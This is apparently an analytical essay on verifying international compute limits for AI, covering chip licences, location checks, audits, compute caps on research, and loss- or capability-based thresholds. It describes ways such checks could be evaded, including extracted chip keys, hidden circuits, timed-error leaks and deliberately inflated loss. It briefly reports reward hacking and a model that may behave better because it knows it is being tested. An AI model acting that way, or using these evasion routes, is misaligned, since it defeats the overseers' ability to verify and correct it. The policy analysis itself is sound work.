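The company in the example trained its model with 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and passed. If training methods have become ten times as efficient since the parties set the limit, the model is as good as one that would have taken 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at that time, well over the limit. In that case, the inspectors have proved from the matching hashes that the company obeyed the limit, but the limit no longer prevents companies from training models as good as those it originally ruled out.

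A chip with offline licensing needs a licence signed by the authority, which covers a certain period or number of operations. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner loads another from a file, which doesn't require an internet connection. Better algorithms don't interfere with the counting, but they increase the capability that developers can get from each licensed operation every year. The authority could issue smaller licences, but these would also restrict chips that serve customers, because a plain count can't distinguish that work from training. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, whether they are training a model or answering questions.

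Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, described by James Petrie and colleagues in a 2025 paper, are meant to let the parties change the rules later. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors the chip's activity. According to Scher and Thiergart, the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. Opening the enclosure destroys the chip. The rules are software, so the parties could change them without replacing hardware, for example by lowering a limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, or by permitting only certain programs instead of counting FLOP.

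*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead proposes taps that are too simple to reprogram, so only the software in the audit room changes. The operator must keep the data behind every hash, or be able to reproduce it, so that inspectors can re-examine old records with new software. Someone cheating today would have to anticipate what auditors will be able to detect in three years. This helps when AI methods change quickly, but by the time inspectors found a violation this way, the forbidden model would already exist.

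Updates are also dangerous for both parties, because anyone who could change the rules alone could shut down a rival's data centres or make the processor leak the rival's secrets. Each party therefore has to inspect and sign the new software. For similar reasons, Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Joint signatures give every party a veto over new limits. Efficiency gains make that veto valuable because, if the limit has to fall every year and one government won't sign, the old limit stays in force and becomes looser in effect each month. The parties could instead let licences lapse unless everyone agrees on a new limit, so that a deadlock would stop the chips, but few governments would accept that for computers their economies depend on. The parties could also sign several years of reductions in advance, though they might misjudge how fast the limit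 needs to fall. Updatable hardware removes the delay of replacing equipment, but the parties still have to agree on the limit.

### Finding a chip by timing its answers

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper, therefore considers the method harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. The weak point is the key, because if someone extracts it, a computer near the server can answer while the chip is somewhere else, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

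CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five ways to check a chip's location, ranging from satellite positioning to sending the chip to an inspector. In the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious cases.

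Location verification was proposed for export controls, where the question is whether a chip has left the country it was sold to. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a declared data centre from a secret one across the same city. This matters because a government breaking an agreement would probably keep its chips at home.

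Better algorithms don't affect the timing of a signal, but they do matter for chips that don't respond. If faults or maintenance leave 1 per cent of 100,000 chips unresponsive at any moment, those 1,000 chips are too few for a 100-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP but more than three times the number needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to follow up on much smaller groups of unresponsive chips as the compute limit fell.

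Location checks are the only mechanism of this kind close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have location verification before export. Legis1 reports that the bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0, and that the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to implement the main requirements. The draft accepts facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals as verification, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

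The same article reports disagreement over whether this is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its later actions make Foster's account easier to believe.

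The bill had not passed as of 3 December. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that it was likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other chip bills. A more cautious House amendment, drafted by Huizenga (2026) in June, would first have the government assess which mechanisms would work. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says he expects the measures to have a good chance as part of a defence bill that President Trump needs to sign. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of them pass at up to 65 per cent.

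Nvidia has acted before Congress. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no starting date. The software reads data from the servers and measures signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), and Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites. The software now covers more than 100,000 chips, compared with the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

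All this is a modest start for an agreement between the United States and China. The Act covers exports, so China wouldn't learn anything from it about the chips that stay in America. It also requires far less than licensing would. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says that the Act doesn't require them. A later law could still add them, though Nvidia has campaigned against any such feature. China would also have little reason to trust reports from software that an American company wrote and runs.

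### Costs and readiness

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target for the added equipment of less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are still only goals, because nobody has built the whole system. For a hall of 10,000 chips at $40,000 each, the limits would be $40 million and $4 million. The paper also assumes cameras, sensors or vetted guards for as long as the system runs, and guards cost about the same at a small site as at a large one. At a site with 290 chips, the 1 per cent target allows $116,000, which wouldn't pay for round-the-clock guards for a year. Efficiency gains therefore make monitoring more expensive even where they don't affect its accuracy, because the parties have to equip many more small sites.

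Some chips already have security features such as confidential computing, in which the chip runs a program in an encrypted area and signs a statement identifying the program. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists the limitations: users have to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys, protection against physical attack is weak, and current versions are generally impractical for training or running the largest models.

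Cryptographic proofs would require less trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program's secret inputs, such as the model's parameters. But producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the program. If a proof took 10,000 times as much, proving even the 1 per cent sample in the example would take 100 times as much computation as the entire training run, whereas repeating the sample takes 1 per cent. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still calls the overhead of existing systems prohibitive and proposes a lighter method. Researchers at the May workshop reported rapid progress, and some expect real-time proofs for frontier models within years, but these would also cover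 only the running of models. Proofs about training are at an earlier stage.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the flexible guarantees in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In May 2026 three organisations, including RAND, were still hiring people to build prototypes of verification systems. The engineering may take no longer than Scher and Thiergart estimated, but funding may have come later than they expected. Baker and colleagues list unsolved research problems, and expect that states could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until researchers solve many of these problems. An agreement signed this winter would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers.

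### Chips without the features

Manufacturers have already sold millions of chips that have no trustworthy way of reporting what they do. Nvidia can add some features through software, such as the location check, but it can't add a sealed enclosure or a better-protected key that way. Baker and colleagues accept that the parties may have to replace insecure chips. Even if every new chip had the full set of features from 2027, the older ones would go on working for years, and a year of algorithmic progress at the middle rate could let each of them do ten times as much.

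At large sites, inspectors can monitor older chips from the outside with cable taps, power meters and cameras, which work whatever the age of the chip. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access to the building can often substitute for advanced technology. An agreement covering large sites therefore needn't wait for a new generation of chips. But these outside methods have wider margins of error than checks built into the chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether they can handle every case. Baker and colleagues also note that the strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chip, so they aren't a simple retrofit.

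Shutdown remains the last resort. It is the only check on known chips that efficiency gains don't weaken at all, because a disconnected chip can't train anything, however good the algorithms become. It is also the most disruptive check, because the same chips serve hospitals, companies and ministries. A government would be much more willing to switch off a few suspicious racks than every chip made before 2027.

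Tampering threatens both old and new chips. Researchers have hidden malicious circuits in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also cites three decades of attempts to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust, which failed for all but the simplest chips. It therefore proposes that each country check with its own devices and compare the results. The countries would share only parts such as glass fibre splitters, which contain no logic and are easy to inspect.

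A hash mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove a violation. Excusing every mismatch would let a cheat pass off violations as faults, but treating every one as a violation would cause enough false alarms to end the agreement. The parties would have to study the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches. Deliberate errors also threaten secrecy, because a rigged device could leak information one bit at a time through the timing of its errors. The draft therefore sets a maximum number of faults, above which they count as suspicious.

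Taps, sensors and audit rooms cannot check an undeclared chip. Of the designs in the table, only the expiring licence would affect one, because the chip would stop working when its licence ran out, wherever it was. But the manufacturer would have had to build the feature in before the sale, and a hidden project would presumably prefer older chips without it.

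## Whether an agreement can slow the efficiency gains themselves

If better algorithms make a compute threshold obsolete and let a smaller hidden project break the agreement, the parties might try to slow algorithmic progress. Even partial success would help. A limit set at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model needs lasts one year if efficiency improves tenfold a year, but almost five years if it improves 1.6-fold a year. Limiting chips might slow progress by itself, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If it doesn't, the parties would have to restrict the research directly, which would be harder to verify than a limit on hardware because inspectors can't count ideas.

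### What 36 innovations took to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute past discoveries used. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those the models inherited from earlier versions. For each one he went back to the paper that introduced it. He estimated the total FLOP of the experiments it described and the combined speed of the chips that ran them. His examples include:

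| Innovation | What it does | Experiments (FLOP) | Chips used (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| AdamW | Rule for updating parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the values inside a model stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
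| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training memory over many chips | Negligible | 51 |

The Transformer's compute total covers every model its inventors trained for the paper, including those trained for comparison. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak throughput could repeat all of that training in about 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, took almost no FLOP to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so developers can check whether the result is as good without training a whole model. Testing them may still use a lot of chips for a short time.

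Barnett then worked out which innovations researchers could still have developed under two kinds of cap. One limits the total operations that a researcher or company may use in a given period, and the other limits the combined speed of their chips. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a cap equal to the combined speed of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

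If all the innovations had contributed equally and their gains multiplied, losing half of them would reduce a tenfold yearly gain to the square root of ten, or about 3.2-fold, and a threshold would last twice as long. But to achieve this, the parties would have to limit every developer to a single server, and the innovations were not equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and the corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text account for 88 per cent of the progress since 2012. Either cap would have allowed the development of the Transformer, but would have been more likely to prevent the discovery of the corrected rule, which required training models of many sizes.

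### Whether the next discoveries will be as cheap

Barnett found that, excluding innovations that took negligible FLOP, the total compute behind each innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4) and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments and about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress by then, even though they are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

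The median for 2028 happens to equal the limit in MIRI's proposed ban, but MIRI would limit each training run, whereas Barnett added up all the experiments in a paper. A paper could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with twenty runs of 5 × 10²² FLOP, each a twentieth of the limit. A ban on large runs therefore restricts research much less than a cap on a laboratory's total compute would.

Researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had it. In the data, groups with faster hardware ran larger experiments. Under a cap, researchers could stop unpromising tests earlier and work with smaller models. Barnett warns that strong caps might push them towards methods that take little compute to discover and help most with small systems. This kind of progress would damage an agreement most, because small systems are the ones a hidden project can train.

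Other gaps in the data make discovery appear to need less compute than it does. Papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. If a team abandoned nine ideas for every one it published, it perhaps used ten times as much compute as the paper suggests. The totals also leave out earlier work that an innovation built on and later tests at larger scale. Such tests matter a great deal to a company about to spend $100 million on one run, but a project that trains small models can try a new method at nearly full size. The study also doesn't cover post-training or the closed companies, which may work differently. It is good evidence that important methods have often come from experiments that used little compute, but it doesn't show how much a cap would slow a leading company in 2027.

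### Banning the research

Barnett also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't rely on chip limits to slow discovery. It would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and half of the 36 innovations would have remained possible under a cap half that size. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include better methods of training over slow networks.

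Inspectors would check the ban largely by monitoring researchers. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Interviewing them would be manageable, because a hundred interviewers who each saw one researcher a day could get through 10,000 in about five months.

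The draft also restricts the medium-sized training runs that it allows under supervision to approved methods, for example those on a whitelist. An inspector would compare the declared code with the list, and repeating samples of the training, as described in the previous section, would confirm that the declared code was what ran. An unfamiliar optimiser or architecture would break the rule and be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. If the list worked, a given number of FLOP would produce about the same capability every year in legal runs, and the parties would have much less reason to keep lowering the threshold.

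Data are a weak point in this scheme. About two-thirds of the efficiency gain that Patel and Han measured came from better training data, so a list of permitted algorithms would leave the larger source of progress unrestricted unless it also covered datasets. A developer could also use only approved code but still train on text written by a secret, stronger model. Nobody would check the methods used in runs below the monitoring threshold, which sixteen H100s can reach in about 18 days.

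The ban would be harder to enforce against states. Scher and colleagues point to experience with restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research, but a nuclear programme needs uranium and an enrichment plant, while a few people with a server can work out a better training method. A government that wanted to cheat could choose loyal researchers and keep them away from interviewers. Ordinary work would also cause disputes, because an engineer who makes a chatbot cheaper to run may find a method that makes training cheaper too. A ban broad enough to stop that would cover a good deal of commercial software work and university computer science, but people could do forbidden research under another name if the ban were narrow.

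Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that progress in AI would weaken it.

### Publishing the research

Plan A, a scenario from AI Futures Project, would instead make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that the first principle is buying time and the second is total research transparency. He wants research to continue at a normal pace, with some progress every year.

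*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an arrangement in which anyone could see roughly what a company's own researchers see, including training code, model designs and scaling curves, and could run the same experiments. The model's parameters and customers' data would stay protected. Once the parties had agreed that a practice was dangerous, outsiders could check whether companies were doing it. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at this, because they know the field and have a reason to report violations.

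By contrast, when Cotra's employer, METR, sent AI companies a questionnaire for a risk report in May, each question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. METR therefore couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and the companies could redact their answers.

Publication only reveals what declared projects do, though, and a covert project can read the same papers. This is the main objection to Plan A, and it is why the plan relies mainly on extra compute for progress. Suppose the legal projects' effective compute grows tenfold a year for three years, or a thousandfold in total. If chips supply a factor of five each year and algorithms a factor of two, a covert project that has a fixed stock of chips but uses the published algorithms ends up with 8 times its original effective compute. If the two factors are swapped, it ends up with 125 times the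 original.

The plan would also steer companies towards algorithmic gains that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks, software tuned to particular hardware, and methods that work only in large runs. The training tasks seem a doubtful example. They are hard to copy today because companies keep them secret, and under full transparency outsiders could presumably see them.

Under Plan A, the world would have a great deal of compute that the rules kept away from the fastest kinds of AI research. If the deal collapsed, companies could quickly redirect it to that research, a danger Tom Davidson of Forethought calls "dry tinder". AI Futures Project acknowledges the objection and mentions a version of the plan that would restrict compute more and algorithms less, which it says would be easier to enforce. But that version would protect less against covert projects, because algorithms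 would supply more of the progress.

Political obstacles may prevent the plan from being adopted. Cotra notes that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

The two policies differ mostly because their designers fear different things. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built by anyone with today's methods could lead to human extinction. In their view, publishing a method that lets a small cluster build it would be a catastrophe even if the legal projects were ahead. AI Futures Project expects the legal projects to stay ahead and to use the extra time for safety research. Under a ban, a government that made a breakthrough in secret would be the only one to have it, a problem that Plan A avoids. Publication is safer if governments are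 likely to cheat and keep what they find, but a ban is safer if the danger is that thousands of groups could use a very efficient method.

### AI systems as researchers

Both policies have to account for the growing role of AI systems in research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

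The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The faster trend appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

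METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. A treaty body would need such estimates to keep a threshold up to date, but publishing its calculations could also accelerate AI developers.

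The parties could also react late if they rely on companies' own warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If capability is improving twice as fast and compute is growing at its old rate, efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it is improving two to three times as fast. She didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. If efficiency used to improve threefold a year, then at 2.5 times that pace it would improve about sixteenfold a year (3^2.5), which is between the middle and high rates used in these calculations. That figure would apply to one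 company's benchmark scores, and nobody outside Anthropic has measured the compute saved.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers reported early signs that this could change soon. For now, AI seems to help researchers a great deal but still needs their direction.

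Partial automation is better for a research ban than full automation would be, because a secret project still needs people who might talk, though fewer of them. Cotra estimates very roughly that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. With the same help, a covert team of 20 could do work that used to take 200 people. Counting and interviewing specialists would become less useful as AI assistance improved, and would fail if AI systems could do the research alone.

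### How much discovery depends on chips

The estimate that doubling progress takes a tenfold rise in productivity already implies that researchers are limited by a shortage of chips. Cotra assumes that labour and the compute for experiments matter about equally to discovery. Labour must then grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly estimates that making staff work four times as fast would speed up AI progress only about 1.75-fold.

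Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the same research group:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips to match. If both labour and research compute doubled, progress would double, and 45 per cent of the speed-up, measured in doublings, would come from the chips. Accounting for the chips' contribution brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, and he concludes that regulators should restrict research compute.

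Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the same evidence differently. Davidson thinks labour growth sped up while compute growth did not, so the doubling rules out some economists' view that the scarcer input limits progress and extra labour achieves little without extra compute. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its research compute, the doubling is weaker evidence than Davidson thinks. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle whether research compute increased, since a company can move chips to experiments without training its final models on more of them.

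Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow research later, or that many future methods will appear only in larger runs. METR saw no bottleneck coming, which counts somewhat against both possibilities, but Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Whitfill and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as much more dependent on compute. In their forecasting model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress too. Because they assume this relationship, their forecast can't be used to prove it.

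The formula makes a cap look far more effective than Barnett's count does. If an agreement cut a company's experimental compute from 100,000 H100s to eight and its staff stayed the same, the formula predicts that progress would be about 70 times slower, whereas Barnett's figure of half the innovations suggests that it would be about half as fast. The formula is not reliable over so large a range. The two calculations also concern different restrictions. Barnett's cap applies to each group separately, so a thousand groups could have 8,000 chips among them and, if they published their results, build on each other's findings. To slow discovery, an agreement would probably have to reduce the total compute used for research as well as the amount any one laboratory holds.

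A less extreme reduction could also be useful. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. By the formula, this cut would slow software progress by a factor of about 1.7, reducing the middle rate from tenfold to 3.9-fold a year. A threshold that would have lasted one year would last about 20 months.

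Limits on research compute may become more effective as AI takes over the work, because AI researchers need chips too. With human researchers, a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress 2.8 times slower by the formula. If AI systems running on the same chips did all the research, the cut would also reduce the labour tenfold, and progress would be ten times slower. AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute, which is between the two figures. But each improvement in efficiency would also let the remaining chips run more or better AI researchers, who could find the next improvement sooner. Davidson thinks there is now stronger evidence that this loop can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, but still considers either outcome plausible.

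## Checking capability or compute use instead of training totals

An agreement could limit capability or compute use instead of training FLOP. In November and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project published proposals for limits based on how well a model predicts text, how it performs in tests, and how companies divide up their chips. The proposals were mainly about "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability, and were meant more for the leading AI companies than for rival governments. The first two kinds of limit would stay meaningful as algorithms improved, and the third could slow that improvement, but inspectors would still need to know where the chips are.

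### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI proposes limits on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting unseen text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence a model gains from one simple process, training to predict a vast amount of text. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence.

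He wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage, which includes a forecast that more transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the rate METR measured for 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, though that rate may not last.

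A loss limit automatically corrects for better pretraining methods. Suppose the parties set it at the loss that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today, and someone then makes training ten times as efficient. Developers would then reach the limit after 10²⁴ FLOP and have to stop. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they could keep training and get a model that would previously have taken 10²⁶. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who calls loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also considers loss a far better guide to capability than total training compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

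Developers can also measure loss at intervals during pretraining, so they could stop at a loss limit before the model was finished. That makes a loss limit nearly as convenient as a FLOP count.

Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic test on different texts and divide them into tokens differently. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, which would put it far beyond OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 if the scales were the same. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects for this. If one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, both have a total loss of 200, or 0.2 per character. Both models would also have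 to be tested on the same text, which the developers must never have trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble such a text.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He supports sharing loss figures but objects to using them as the main limit, first of all because they don't register what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

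| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound".

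The same is true of newer models. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and by 0.011, more than five times as much, between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The score rose by nearly the same amount each time, 4.7 points and then 4.8.

This is strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but a FLOP threshold has nearly the same weakness, since post-training adds little to total FLOP. Unlike a FLOP threshold, a loss limit fixes the pretraining half of the problem, though post-training may be enough to defeat it. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

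Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers pay for the finished model and several ordinary training choices can raise the loss without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. Auditors would spot that at once, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for plausible reasons. To catch subtler cases, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives.

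Loss can also rank models wrongly when developers are honest, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. For example, a model choosing between two answers might be right 90 per cent of the time but always give its choice a probability of 99.9 per cent. Its rare mistakes then raise its loss to 0.69. A second model that is right 80 per cent of the time, and gives its choice a probability of 80 per cent, has a loss of only 0.50. A loss limit would treat the second model as more advanced, although it is less accurate. The effect is probably small between models that developers train in similar ways, but it makes small differences in loss a less reliable guide to capability.

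The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in how one of them scores attempts can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, misaligned behaviour was less common in those with stronger pretraining, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The evidence doesn't settle which risk is greater. Either way, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the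 limit doesn't measure.

A loss limit also doesn't stop research. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", a stock of better algorithms that companies discover but may not use. If efficiency kept improving tenfold a year and the limit held for two years, a company could raise its effective compute a hundredfold soon after the limit ended. More seriously for an international agreement, someone could steal the algorithms while the limit was in force, and a hidden project could then train a model at the limit with a hundredth of the chips needed before.

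Larsen and colleagues nonetheless think the proposal would be good on balance if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would buy time and create a standard that people could improve. They would support it more strongly if it came with restrictions on algorithmic progress.

### Limits on tested ability

Test scores for the finished model reflect every source of improvement, including post-training and distillation. A small model distilled from a large one gets the same score as the original if it performs as well, however little compute it took to train. A capability limit therefore corrects for efficiency gains more completely than a loss limit, and the parties don't need to argue about what belongs in a training total.

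Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three other kinds of measurement: a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are. He and OpenAI disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki also asked for "other measurements". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a later post by OpenAI's leaders also proposes using loss alongside other tests, but leaves the exact threshold open.

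A lasting limit on capability would need a scale that combines many tests, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, since any single test soon becomes too easy. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that a model can get a score without taking every test. Harder tests can be added to the scale as old ones get too easy.

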